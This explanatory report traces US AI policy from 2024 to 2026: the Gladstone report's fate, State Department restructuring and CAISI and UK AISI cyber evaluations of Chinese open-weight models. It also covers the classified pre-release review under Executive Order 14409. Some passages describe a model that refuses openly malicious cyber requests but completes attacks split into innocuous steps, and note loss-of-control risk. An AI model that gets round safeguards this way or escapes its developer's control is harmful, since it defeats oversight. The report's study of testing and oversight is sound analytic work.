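President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A week earlier, the outgoing administration had issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a rule that would have limited exports of advanced chips to most of the world. It would also have required a license to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but exempted open-weight models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework. That decision left in place the older chip controls aimed at China, which date from 7 October 2022. The Gladstone report can't have been the source of those controls, because the State Department invited bids for it nineteen days after they were issued.

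In July 2025, the administration set out its own approach in America's AI Action Plan. The plan describes Biden's order as the start of "an onerous regulatory regime", according to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. It promotes open-weight models because start-ups can adapt them, researchers can study them, and businesses can use them without sending sensitive data to another company. It also argues that American open models could become a world standard. It treats the decision to publish a model's weights as "fundamentally up to the developer".

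The same plan also directs CAISI, the testing unit at NIST, to work with developers and other agencies to evaluate frontier models for risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The reasoning is that America leads in AI, so its adversaries' models will probably soon be able to do whatever its best models can do now. The two policies conflict if testing shows that a model is dangerous and its developer still wants to publish the weights. The plan does not explain who would prevail, whereas the Gladstone report's recommendations would have let the government stop publication.

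The administration has also made progress on most of the 103 recommendations in its plan, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. Many of them name the agency that must do the work, and the officials who wrote them worked for the president. Gladstone could also name agencies, but it had no power to give them orders.

### The recommendations and later policy

In the table, "coincidence" means the government did something similar to what the report recommended, but there is no good evidence that the report was the reason. "Rejected" means the government chose a contrary policy, whether or not officials considered Gladstone's recommendation.

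| Proposal | Nearest later policy | Evidence of a link | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Observatory to monitor the field | The 2025 plan tells agencies to gather intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects | Timing only; the plan's effort looks abroad | Partial coincidence |
| Mandatory safeguards for developers | Evaluations in partnership with developers under the 2025 plan | Timing only; Biden's reporting duties came before the report and ended in 2025 | Rejected |
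| Tighter chip controls, with monitoring on the chip | The 2025 plan explores checks on a chip's location and seeks new controls on parts of chipmaking machines | Weak; chip controls began in 2022, and location checks do not detect training runs | Coincidence |
| Federal money for safety research | A program in the 2025 plan on understanding and controlling AI, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA | Timing only; the plan's main reason is reliable use in defense | Coincidence |
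| Licensing by a new regulator, and a ceiling on training | The senators' failed bill; Executive Order 14409 of 2026, which rules out reading it as a licensing power | The senators took their threshold from Biden's order | Rejected |
| Ban on publishing powerful weights | The 2025 plan supports open-weight models | None | Rejected |
| International AI Agency and joint controls with allies | The 2025 plan seeks export controls with allies and avoids relying on treaty bodies alone | Timing only; the government was already seeking allied controls | Agency rejected; allied controls a coincidence |

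Nothing in the table counts as adoption of a recommendation. Greg Allen's forecast about the ceiling on training has been right so far. The proposed regulator seems no closer to being created. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass only "minimally burdensome" AI laws and not to create an agency to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others*.

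Research funding is where the 2025 plan comes closest to the report's recommendations, though its reasons differ. The plan says that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and treats this as a problem chiefly because the military can't depend on a system whose behavior it can't predict. Harris and colleagues wanted similar research because they feared that a powerful system would escape control. Research into a model's internal workings could serve both purposes, so Gladstone got something close to what it wanted from an administration that rejected most of its regulatory program.

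### Gladstone's later work

Congress did not pass the AI safety legislation that Mark Beall's super PAC had sought for 2024. The Harris brothers continued to raise concerns about security. In June 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported Gladstone's claim that people at AI companies were running experiments on laptops without proper supervision.

Harris and Harris's largest later project was the 2025 report on a possible national effort to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every task. They spent a year on it and interviewed more than a hundred specialists, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers and data center builders. They asked what would go wrong if the government started such an effort, and concluded that China could steal or sabotage the work. They did not argue for or against starting one.

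The most concrete evidence came from a visit to a working data center in November 2024 with former special forces operators. One judged that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The center's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year, at a facility worth about $2 billion. The brothers removed the method from the public version, so readers cannot check the estimate. They said simple additions to the building would block the cheapest forms of the attack. They also warned about the small chips that monitor servers and keep running when the servers are off. One Taiwanese company makes about 70% of these chips, and anyone who compromised them could get into many of the world's AI data centers.

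The brothers also changed their strategy in the 2025 report. In 2024 they wanted legal limits on American developers and an international agency to check compliance. A year later they wrote that the United States must gain and keep a substantial lead over China, partly by delaying Chinese progress. They also ruled out cooperation with China or Russia for the time being. They still feared loss of control and presented the lead as a way to gain time to solve it. TIME reports that they also wanted the people in charge of containing AI to be able to block more capable systems.

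This shift makes it harder to tell whether Gladstone influenced the Trump administration. The brothers' new emphasis on security and competition with China was already common in Washington, so similarities between their views and later policy may mean that Gladstone had moved toward the government's views.

The brothers spoke with dozens of congressional offices to learn what lawmakers might accept, and with officials from dozens of departments and agencies about who should run a national project. They concluded that the Energy Department was the most likely overseer, but most of the specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that the government could run such a project well from day to day. Officials influenced the report through these conversations, but the conversations aren't evidence that it influenced them.

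The authors told TIME that the unredacted version had circulated inside the White House, which did not respond to a request for comment. The AI Action Plan came out three months later and called for data centers that could withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". It also proposed new security standards for them and called for keeping foreign adversaries' technology out of the infrastructure behind American AI. This is the closest match between official policy and anything Gladstone has published. If the authors are right about the circulation, the report could have influenced the plan.

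The match is still not distinctive enough to show that the report influenced the action plan. Security researchers had published a detailed standard for protecting AI models from top state attackers in 2024, and Harris and Harris used it as their starting point. The plan's high-security centers are for military and intelligence work, while Harris and Harris were mainly worried about the private companies that train frontier models. Their more unusual ideas, such as an American replacement for the server-monitoring chips and attack drills led by special forces veterans, do not appear in the plan. The report may have strengthened an argument that officials were already hearing, but there is no evidence that it gave them a new one.

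In a White House memo of April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that foreign groups, mainly in China, were running "industrial-scale" campaigns to extract American AI models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He added that the thieves could not reproduce the models' full capabilities. Someone who stole a complete set of weights could, so the memo appears to describe a lesser form of copying than the theft of weights that Gladstone's sources had alleged. The memo supports the brothers' general warning about Chinese espionage but does not confirm their most serious claim.

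## How does the State Department judge AI against US interests?

The State Department judges AI by its effect on America's position abroad and divides the work among bureaus with different aims. In March 2024, an official confirmed to Egan that the department had commissioned the Gladstone report and described it as part of a constant assessment of whether AI was "aligned" with US interests, in the foreign-policy sense. Egan paraphrased the official, so "aligned" may be the reporter's word.

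Diplomats care about technical alignment only for its consequences. An unreliable American model that sells well abroad could serve US interests until it caused a serious accident.

The State Department does not appear to have published a method for judging AI against US interests. Such a method would list the interests at stake, specify what evidence counts for or against each, and include a rule for resolving conflicts between them. The nearest thing from that time is a mission statement, the department's *Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2024), which describes a small office that helped coordinate policy on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. The office's first task was to carry out an international strategy for the United States that "furthers its competitive advantages", and it also managed cooperation with allies. The statement sets out these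 goals but doesn't explain how staff should decide whether a particular AI system or policy helped.

The lack of a rule for resolving conflicts between US interests matters most. Keeping a powerful model out of foreign hands may protect the country from attack, but it also gives foreign customers a reason to buy from someone else. In 2026, American diplomats had to defend both the aim of protecting the country and the aim of keeping those customers.

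### The offices that do the work

In 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio reorganized the State Department. Its *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025) set out the plan for more than 300 bureaus and offices. Five parts of the department have the most to do with AI.

| Part of the department | Its concern with AI | What the 2025 plan changed |
|---|---|---|
| Arms Control and Nonproliferation | The spread of weapons and of the technology behind them | Merged two bureaus, including the one that commissioned the Gladstone report |
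| Emerging Threats | Hostile uses of AI, along with threats in cyberspace, space and under the sea | Created the bureau from three cyber offices and one arms control office |
| Cyberspace and Digital Policy | Diplomacy on digital technology | Moved the bureau under the economic under secretary and gave it the technology envoy's work |
| Intelligence and Research | Analysis of foreign developments for diplomats | Closed its Office of Analytic Outreach |
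| Economic affairs | Trade, technological leadership and foreign markets | Added the cyber bureau and several science and technology functions |

The closure of the intelligence bureau's Office of Analytic Outreach matters for commissioned assessments because the office brought in outside experts to talk with government analysts and policymakers. Other offices can still do this, but the bureau no longer has one that specializes in it.

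No single office now holds the whole mandate that led to the Gladstone report. The merged bureau kept the nonproliferation programs, while Emerging Threats, which leads on AI threats, was to receive no offices from the old nonproliferation bureau. An official who wanted a successor to the Gladstone report might therefore find that one bureau is responsible for the subject and the other has experience funding such work. Both bureaus report to the same under secretary, Thomas DiNanno, who can tell them to cooperate.

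No part of the State Department is obviously responsible for loss-of-control risk. The 2022 tender covered accidents and misalignment as well as deliberate harm. DiNanno told the Senate in March 2026 that Emerging Threats would promote American AI security as "the international gold standard" and impose costs on adversaries who behave maliciously with AI. The bureau's general responsibility for AI-related threats to national security could cover an American system that escaped its developer's control, but nothing in DiNanno's account suggests that anyone is working on that.

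### Security and commerce in separate chains

GAO, Congress's audit office, described the cyber bureau in 2025 as leading and coordinating the department's policy on cyberspace and digital technologies. Before the reorganization, the bureau reported to the deputy secretary, who could weigh security against trade. It now reports to the under secretary responsible for economic growth, while Emerging Threats reports to the under secretary responsible for arms control. If the two bureaus disagree about, for example, selling an advanced model to a Gulf state, neither under secretary can overrule the other, so the dispute has to go to the secretary or a deputy.

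Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, called the cyber bureau's move a demotion and reported that the changes alarmed experts and former officials. The department justified the new structure by saying the old one had too many offices with overlapping duties. The plan removed some of that overlap but added more in cybersecurity. According to DiNanno, Emerging Threats leads the department's cybersecurity efforts "alongside" the cyber bureau.

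The merger of arms control with nonproliferation also divided specialists. According to the Arms Control Association's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*, it would further shrink a workforce that had been in decline since 1999, when the government folded an independent arms control agency into the department. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, replied that replacing two assistant secretaries with one would do no harm, because Russia and China had little interest in serious negotiation and both bureaus had offices working on biological weapons. It thought the department's funding and support for the staff would matter much more.

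The plan looks worse by that test than the merger alone would suggest. The department expected layoffs and voluntary departures to remove 245 of the 1,099 domestic staff (22%) in the arms control under secretary's group of bureaus, and 297 of 709 (42%) in the economic group. The plan doesn't show how many of these people worked on AI, and some of the losses may have been in administration. But the department was giving both groups wider duties on technology while cutting their staff.

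Emerging Threats was also the department's second attempt at such a bureau. The Arms Control Association reported that in October 2020 Christopher Ford, who then ran the nonproliferation bureau, argued that the department needed full-time specialists in fields that included AI and machine learning. Three months later, Secretary Mike Pompeo approved a bureau for them. The State Department's *Secretary Pompeo Approves New Cyberspace Security and Emerging Technologies Bureau* (2021) announced the decision on 7 January 2021, thirteen days before that administration left office. The Biden administration set up the cyber bureau instead. For about five years, officials had agreed that the department needed expertise in emerging technology but repeatedly changed where to put it.

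The new bureau formally opened in March 2026 under Anny Vu, a career diplomat who had recently been the senior American diplomat in Beijing. By then its design differed from the plan. ABC News lists five offices: Cybersecurity, Critical Infrastructure Security, Disruptive Technology, Space Security and Threat Assessment. AI seems to belong in Disruptive Technology, and Threat Assessment would be a natural sponsor for outside studies.

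The bureau's resources are hard to judge. Computer Weekly's *US government launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* reported that the State Department had not disclosed its budget, its staffing or how it would work with the NSA. David Small, a board member at the technology company Xcape, expected the bureau to produce sanctions and treaty language more than technical fixes. He compared hiring cyber experts into the department to asking a diplomat "to debug a kernel panic", a crash at the core of an operating system. That comparison is too harsh on a bureau whose job is diplomacy, but diplomats do need someone they trust to explain a technical danger before they can negotiate sensibly about it.

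### The advisory board's study

In October 2022, the month of the Gladstone tender, the department also asked its International Security Advisory Board, a standing committee of independent experts, how AI and related technologies would affect arms control, nonproliferation and verification (checking whether countries keep their agreements). Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023) reports that the department released the board's 68-page answer on 16 November 2023, more than three months before it received the Gladstone report.

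The board asked how AI would affect the department's existing tasks, a question closer to the department's daily work than Gladstone's plan was. It found benefits as well as dangers. AI could help analysts notice early signs of a secret nuclear program, such as a subtle shift from civilian to military research. The board advised the department to work with the intelligence agencies on detecting such signs.

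The advice is sensible, but rare violations are hard to find even with a good detector. A system might monitor 10,000 laboratories, ten of which are secretly making weapons. If it caught 90% of the violators and wrongly flagged 2% of the innocent laboratories, it would flag nine violators and about 200 innocent laboratories, so only about 4% of its alarms would be genuine. That would still be useful, because inspectors could check about 209 laboratories instead of 10,000. But an alarm alone would not justify accusing a country of breaking a treaty. The AI verification system that President Trump has proposed for the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, faces the same difficulty. DiNanno told the Senate that the department wanted to make that system a reality "in the very near term".

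The board concluded that AI was likely to make biological and chemical weapons easier to develop, partly by reducing the research needed to find candidates. It was less sure about timing, and it reported "no consensus in the U.S. government" on how to approach the combination of AI and biotechnology. An official reading the Gladstone report a few months later could therefore have known that agencies disagreed about one of its main subjects.

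The board recommended working more closely with biotechnology companies and preparing with allies for misuse. It also advised on human control, diplomacy on autonomous weapons, and the security of gene synthesis (the manufacture of DNA to order). Gene synthesis is a good place to stop an attacker because someone with a dangerous design on a computer still has to turn it into physical material. Suppliers can compare each order with the genes of known pathogens, but an AI tool might design a sequence that works like a known toxin without resembling it closely enough to trigger the check.

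Edwin Dorn, the board's chair, wrote in a letter dated 31 October 2023 that the department and its partners would need to make "fundamental changes". The department doesn't appear to have published a reply to each recommendation. Some policies match the board's advice, but their dates rarely suggest that the board caused them. For instance, the board warned that export controls left foreign customers free to rent computing power through the cloud, but President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, which covered some of those customers, the day before the date on Dorn's letter. On autonomous weapons, the department launched a non-binding declaration on the military use of AI in February 2023, while the board was still working. The department's later funding for research on molecular models fits the board's advice on biology better, but it fits the bureau's older interests equally well.

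### The "kill switch" cable

On 16 July 2026, Rubio sent diplomats worldwide talking points on AI. The previous month, foreign customers had suddenly lost access to two Anthropic models because of Commerce Department restrictions. The restrictions lasted less than three weeks, but some foreign politicians concluded that Washington could switch off technology their countries depended on.

The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*, a Reuters story, quotes two members of the European Parliament. Christophe Grudler of France said the United States held "a real ‘kill-switch’ over essential technologies" and was willing to use it. Aura Salla of Finland said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government could end overnight. Asian technology executives used the disruption to promote their own products.

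Rubio answered that there is "no government 'magic button'" and that pausing narrow uses, or requiring 30 days of testing before a release, does not amount to a kill switch. He may well be right if "kill switch" means a hidden mechanism inside American software, and nobody quoted in the story offers evidence of one. But Grudler and Salla were worried about legal power, and a government that can order an American company to stop serving foreigners doesn't need a hidden mechanism. The June restrictions also affected more than a narrow use, because Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone. The cable's talking points also referred to "requiring" a testing window, although the president's order of 2 June had asked companies to submit their models voluntarily, so they made American policy sound stricter than it was.

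Whether a foreign customer keeps using an American model depends on how likely it thinks another interruption is. If a company gains $1 million a year by using the best American model instead of a local one, and would lose $10 million if it were suddenly cut off, it should stay with the American model as long as it puts the chance of a cutoff below 10% a year. Before June, many customers probably put that chance near zero. A diplomat's reassurance won't bring it back to zero while the government still has the legal power to cut off access. A published rule on when the government may use that power, and with how much notice, would do more to reassure customers.

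Most of the other talking points were commercial. Rubio asked diplomats to oppose "digital sovereignty" measures, which in the cable included rules on storing data locally, network fees and local standards for moderating content. He also asked them to present American AI products as the best available and efforts to build rival systems from scratch as a waste of time and money. When reporters asked about the cable, the department referred them to an editorial by Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, who called attempts to replace American technology "backward and counterproductive".

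So the economic side of the department had to defend a decision made elsewhere on security grounds. The episode is also the clearest public example of judging AI against US interests in practice. The talking points present foreign use of American AI as an interest worth protecting, and security restrictions as compatible with it. They give no indication of how much foreign business the government would give up for a given gain in security.

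### "Super intelligence"

On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the government would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", saying that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The same day, Michael Drager, a deputy assistant secretary, told staff in the bureau that runs American missions to the UN and other international bodies to make the change in all their documents and positions. ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that American representatives used the new term at a Security Council meeting on AI the next day.

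In October the order expanded to the whole department. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes a cable that covered emails, speeches, websites and official titles but left legal language and historical records unchanged.

The new name is easy to confuse with "superintelligence" as researchers use the word. A diplomat who now warns about the risks of "super intelligence" could mean a system that might escape human control or a program that translates visa forms. Foreign officials who know the technical sense might take a routine statement as an admission that the United States has built superintelligence. The exception for legal language avoids some problems with contracts and treaties, but a speech and the agreement it describes may then use different names for the same technology.

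The new name has already caused a little diplomatic friction. Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Alexander Alimov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said Moscow was concerned and linked the change to an American strategy of technological dominance. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and Russian officials criticize American technology policy whatever the US calls AI. Confusion in technical talks is a more serious concern, because negotiators have to agree on what they are discussing before they can limit it.

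### Talks with China and with allies

In May 2024, the State Department's acting technology envoy and a White House official led an American delegation that met Chinese officials in Geneva to discuss AI risk. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This statement of principle included no way to check compliance, but it dealt with one of the few AI dangers on which the two governments had an obvious common interest.

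The 2025 plan abolished the envoy's office and moved its work to the cyber bureau. The Emerging Threats bureau leads on AI threats, so either bureau could reasonably claim responsibility for the next round of talks. The Associated Press expected AI to be a key topic when Xi visited Washington in late September 2026. It also reported that Trump had rejected efforts to slow AI development through more government oversight and wanted to stay ahead of China. Under that policy, American diplomats could still discuss accidents, nuclear command or terrorist attacks, but they could hardly offer to limit frontier model development.

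Under Secretary DiNanno has set another condition, that arms control agreements be "verifiable and enforceable". This would rule out most conceivable AI agreements for now, because nobody has a reliable way to check what another country is training in its data centers. The demand is reasonable for missiles, which satellites and inspectors can count. Governments could still agree to warn each other about serious AI incidents. That requires much less verification, since each side gains from a prompt warning even if it doubts the other's honesty. The department already runs a center that exchanges notifications under arms control agreements, and the 2025 plan moved it into the intelligence bureau.

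The difficulty with allies is trust more than verification. The advisory board wanted the department to work with them towards a shared understanding of how people might misuse AI in biotechnology. Allied governments are less likely to rely on an American assessment of these dangers if they suspect the next one will lead to them losing access to a model.

### What the department can and cannot do

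Unlike Commerce and the NSA, the State Department does not test AI models, and it lacks Commerce's power to restrict exports of most commercial technology. Its diplomats must rely on those agencies, the developer or outside experts to learn what a model can do.

The department has some power of its own. It keeps the US Munitions List, and companies need its license to export anything on it. The advisory board asked which software and technology belong there, which could become important for AI designed specifically for weapons. General-purpose models fall under Commerce's rules, although State is among the departments that review Commerce's export license applications. State can also keep people out of the country. DiNanno reported that visa denials to protect sensitive technology rose by more than 100% in 2025 and mainly affected Chinese nationals. The denials may prevent some theft, but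 the figure does not show how many of those people posed a real danger, and the US loses a researcher when it refuses a student who would have stayed to work in American AI research.

The State Department's embassies can also learn things that testing a model can't reveal, such as whether a foreign government would honor an agreement or how an ally would react to losing access. Assessing whether AI serves US interests requires both kinds of knowledge. The embassies' knowledge would have been especially useful in June 2026, before Commerce acted. The July cable shows diplomats dealing with the foreign reaction afterward.

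## How does the government now assess individual AI models?

The US government now tests individual AI models in addition to commissioning general reports. The two main bodies involved in testing are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, and the NSA. CAISI has published some of its results. The NSA has the deciding role in a classified process that President Trump ordered in June 2026 through Executive Order 14409.

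A test answers a much narrower question than a report does. Officials could not check the Gladstone report's claims about future systems, but a tester can give a model 41 known software flaws and count how many it turns into working attacks. That count helps officials decide what to do about that model, such as whether to give software companies time to fix their products before the public can use it. Officials can't use it to decide whether to license AI developers or to predict what models will be able to do in 2028. President Trump has also commissioned a general report on the risks of AI from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

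### CAISI's access to models

CAISI tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers. It announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

Under the new agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release. Developers may also hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testing a version that doesn't refuse shows whether a model is unable to write an attack or merely trained to decline, which matters because attackers often find ways around refusals.

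The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

CAISI also has a small budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, ABC News reports. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days of starting, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, its parent agency, is now its acting director. By late October CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with the president's preferred term for AI.

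### Tests of two Chinese models

The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI dated its assessment 8 July, about three weeks later. CAISI could download the weights and run the model on its own servers, so it didn't have to negotiate access. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's reported scores to make sure it had set the model up properly.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model with two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview) and one from OpenAI (GPT-5.5). For the tests of ability, CAISI used versions of the American models without some of their safeguards. These are some of the scores, in percent:

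| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite software in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
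| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve advanced high school mathematics problems | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The tests in the last two rows have become too easy to separate strong models, so close scores on them don't show that the Chinese model has caught up. The hacking and programming tests show a wide gap. PortBench is especially useful because CAISI wrote it and has not published it, so developers can't easily train a model on its answers. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on its own uncontaminated programming test, CAISI found the model significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which is older than both. An official who relied on Z.ai's account would have overestimated how close China was to the frontier in software engineering.

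CAISI also needs to compare models that took different sets of tests. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each test-taker together. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten:

odds ratio = 10^(lead in points ÷ 400)

Suppose a model has even odds of solving a certain task. A model 200 points ahead would have odds of about 3.2 to one, or a 76% chance, and a model 400 points ahead would have odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance.

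By this measure, GLM-5.2 matched the overall ability of an American model released six months earlier and the cyber ability of one released four months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs its own tests, which partly check results like these. It found that one open-weight model was four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. If the gap keeps narrowing, defenders will have less time to prepare before anyone can download a model as capable as the latest closed ones.

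The results on safeguards are harder to interpret. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but none of ten tasks that built an attack step by step without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. But CAISI scored those answers on compliance and level of detail, not accuracy, so a detailed but wrong answer would count as a safeguard failure even though it might set an attacker back. In any case, users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards.

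The second test was faster. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The two governments' testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint assessment on 23 July, while the weights were still private. In one exercise, the model had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers in 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the best models did so in six or seven. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, which the most capable models achieved for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

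If every attempt has the same chance of success, one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one in some ways, since it had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had made sure a route existed. UK AISI and CAISI therefore limited their conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker has already entered. Many small businesses and local governments probably have small, weakly defended networks.

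CAISI then stopped publishing such results. Congress began asking why in August, ABC News reports. The center has kept working on methods. In October, the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the chemistry risks of AI models, through a partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In November, the center asked for public comments on draft guidance, as announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it, which is the right thing to measure if the worry is that AI will help amateurs make weapons. Good public methods let outsiders run better tests, but they don't show how any particular model did on the government's own tests.

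### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to set up a separate process. NIST has only a consulting role, and the order doesn't mention CAISI. Section 3 works as follows:

1. **Benchmark.** The agencies develop a classified way to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set a threshold.
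2. **Designation.** The NSA director determines which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
3. **Government access.** A developer can let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's secrets.
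4. **Partners.** The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that get early access.
5. **No license.** Nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or permit for developing or releasing a model.

Early access to a model that finds software flaws is meant to give defenders a head start. If the maker of a hospital records system gets the model a month before criminals do, the company has time to find and fix flaws that they would have exploited.

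The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, not before release to the public. For example, a developer might give a model to the government on 1 March, to banks and power companies on 31 March, and to everyone in May. The White House order does not limit how long the partners' stage may last, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

The benchmark also covers only cyber capability. A model could be too weak at hacking to reach the threshold and still be very good at helping someone make a pathogen. Loss-of-control risk overlaps more with cyber capability, since a model that can break into computers would be harder to contain. But loss of control depends on what a model does without being told to, and this kind of benchmark only tests what it can do when instructed. CAISI's agreements and its work on chemistry and biology, done on a budget of $10 million, cover some of what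 the order leaves out.

The Congressional Research Service points to other gaps. A major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find a problem. The order came with no new money. If agencies collect sensitive details of many companies' models, the agencies' computers also become a more attractive target for spies.

The clause ruling out licenses limits the government less than it appears to. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president couldn't have created a licensing system without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. The clause also applies only to Section 3, so it doesn't limit agencies' powers under other laws, such as export controls.

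Some critics say a licensing system exists in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only". The best evidence for this is from late June 2026, when OpenAI agreed, at the government's request and without any public order, to restrict its new models to partners the government had vetted. A company can legally refuse such a request. But that same month the Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing might harm its business. Large developers therefore face pressure to comply even though the order itself is voluntary.

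### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

Axios reported in August that the framework excludes open models. The exclusion makes sense for Chinese companies, which were never going to submit their models to the NSA, but it also leaves out American companies that publish weights. Review before release matters most for open models because publication can't be undone. A test like the one CAISI ran on GLM-5.2 may be the only government check on these models, and it can come after the weights are public.

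Large developers know more about the rules than their smaller competitors do. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview that big companies received, and that groups on both the left and the right want the text published. The framework excludes open models, which reduces the harm to those developers for now. A start-up building a closed model is worse off because it may have to plan a release around rules it has never seen. Conner (2026) also asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, Britain's testers, whose joint work with CAISI is among the most informative the US government has published, could lose access to those models.

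On 1 September 2026, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four parts of the government for the text of the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies. It sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that the order classifies only the benchmark, and that the framework appears unclassified because officials have acknowledged it and shown it to companies.

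The wording of the order supports the first half of that argument, because the word "classified" appears in the paragraph on the benchmark but not in the one on the framework. The president therefore didn't require officials to keep the framework secret, but they can classify a document without a specific instruction. Sharing the framework with companies doesn't prove that it is unclassified, because the government regularly shares classified material with cleared contractors.

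The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October, the government told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found (60 pages). Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a blog post on the government's letter, found no court ruling on the withholding as of early November.

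The government had to list the records it withheld. One is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government cites for the framework's legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The first message is dated 25 June, so officials were approving partners five weeks before they finished the document that was supposed to govern the process.

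### Should anyone check the NSA's tests?

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes.

The NSA is likely to make mistakes even if everyone there is competent and honest. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report with the British two weeks later. That difference hardly matters when comparing models, but if the threshold for a covered model were 23%, it would decide whether the government asked for early access. Officials would also have to choose how many attempts a model gets, how much computation it may use and whether its safeguards are off, and each choice can change the score. When the same agency makes all these choices in secret, nobody else can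 tell whether a model fell below the threshold because it was safe or because the test was badly designed.

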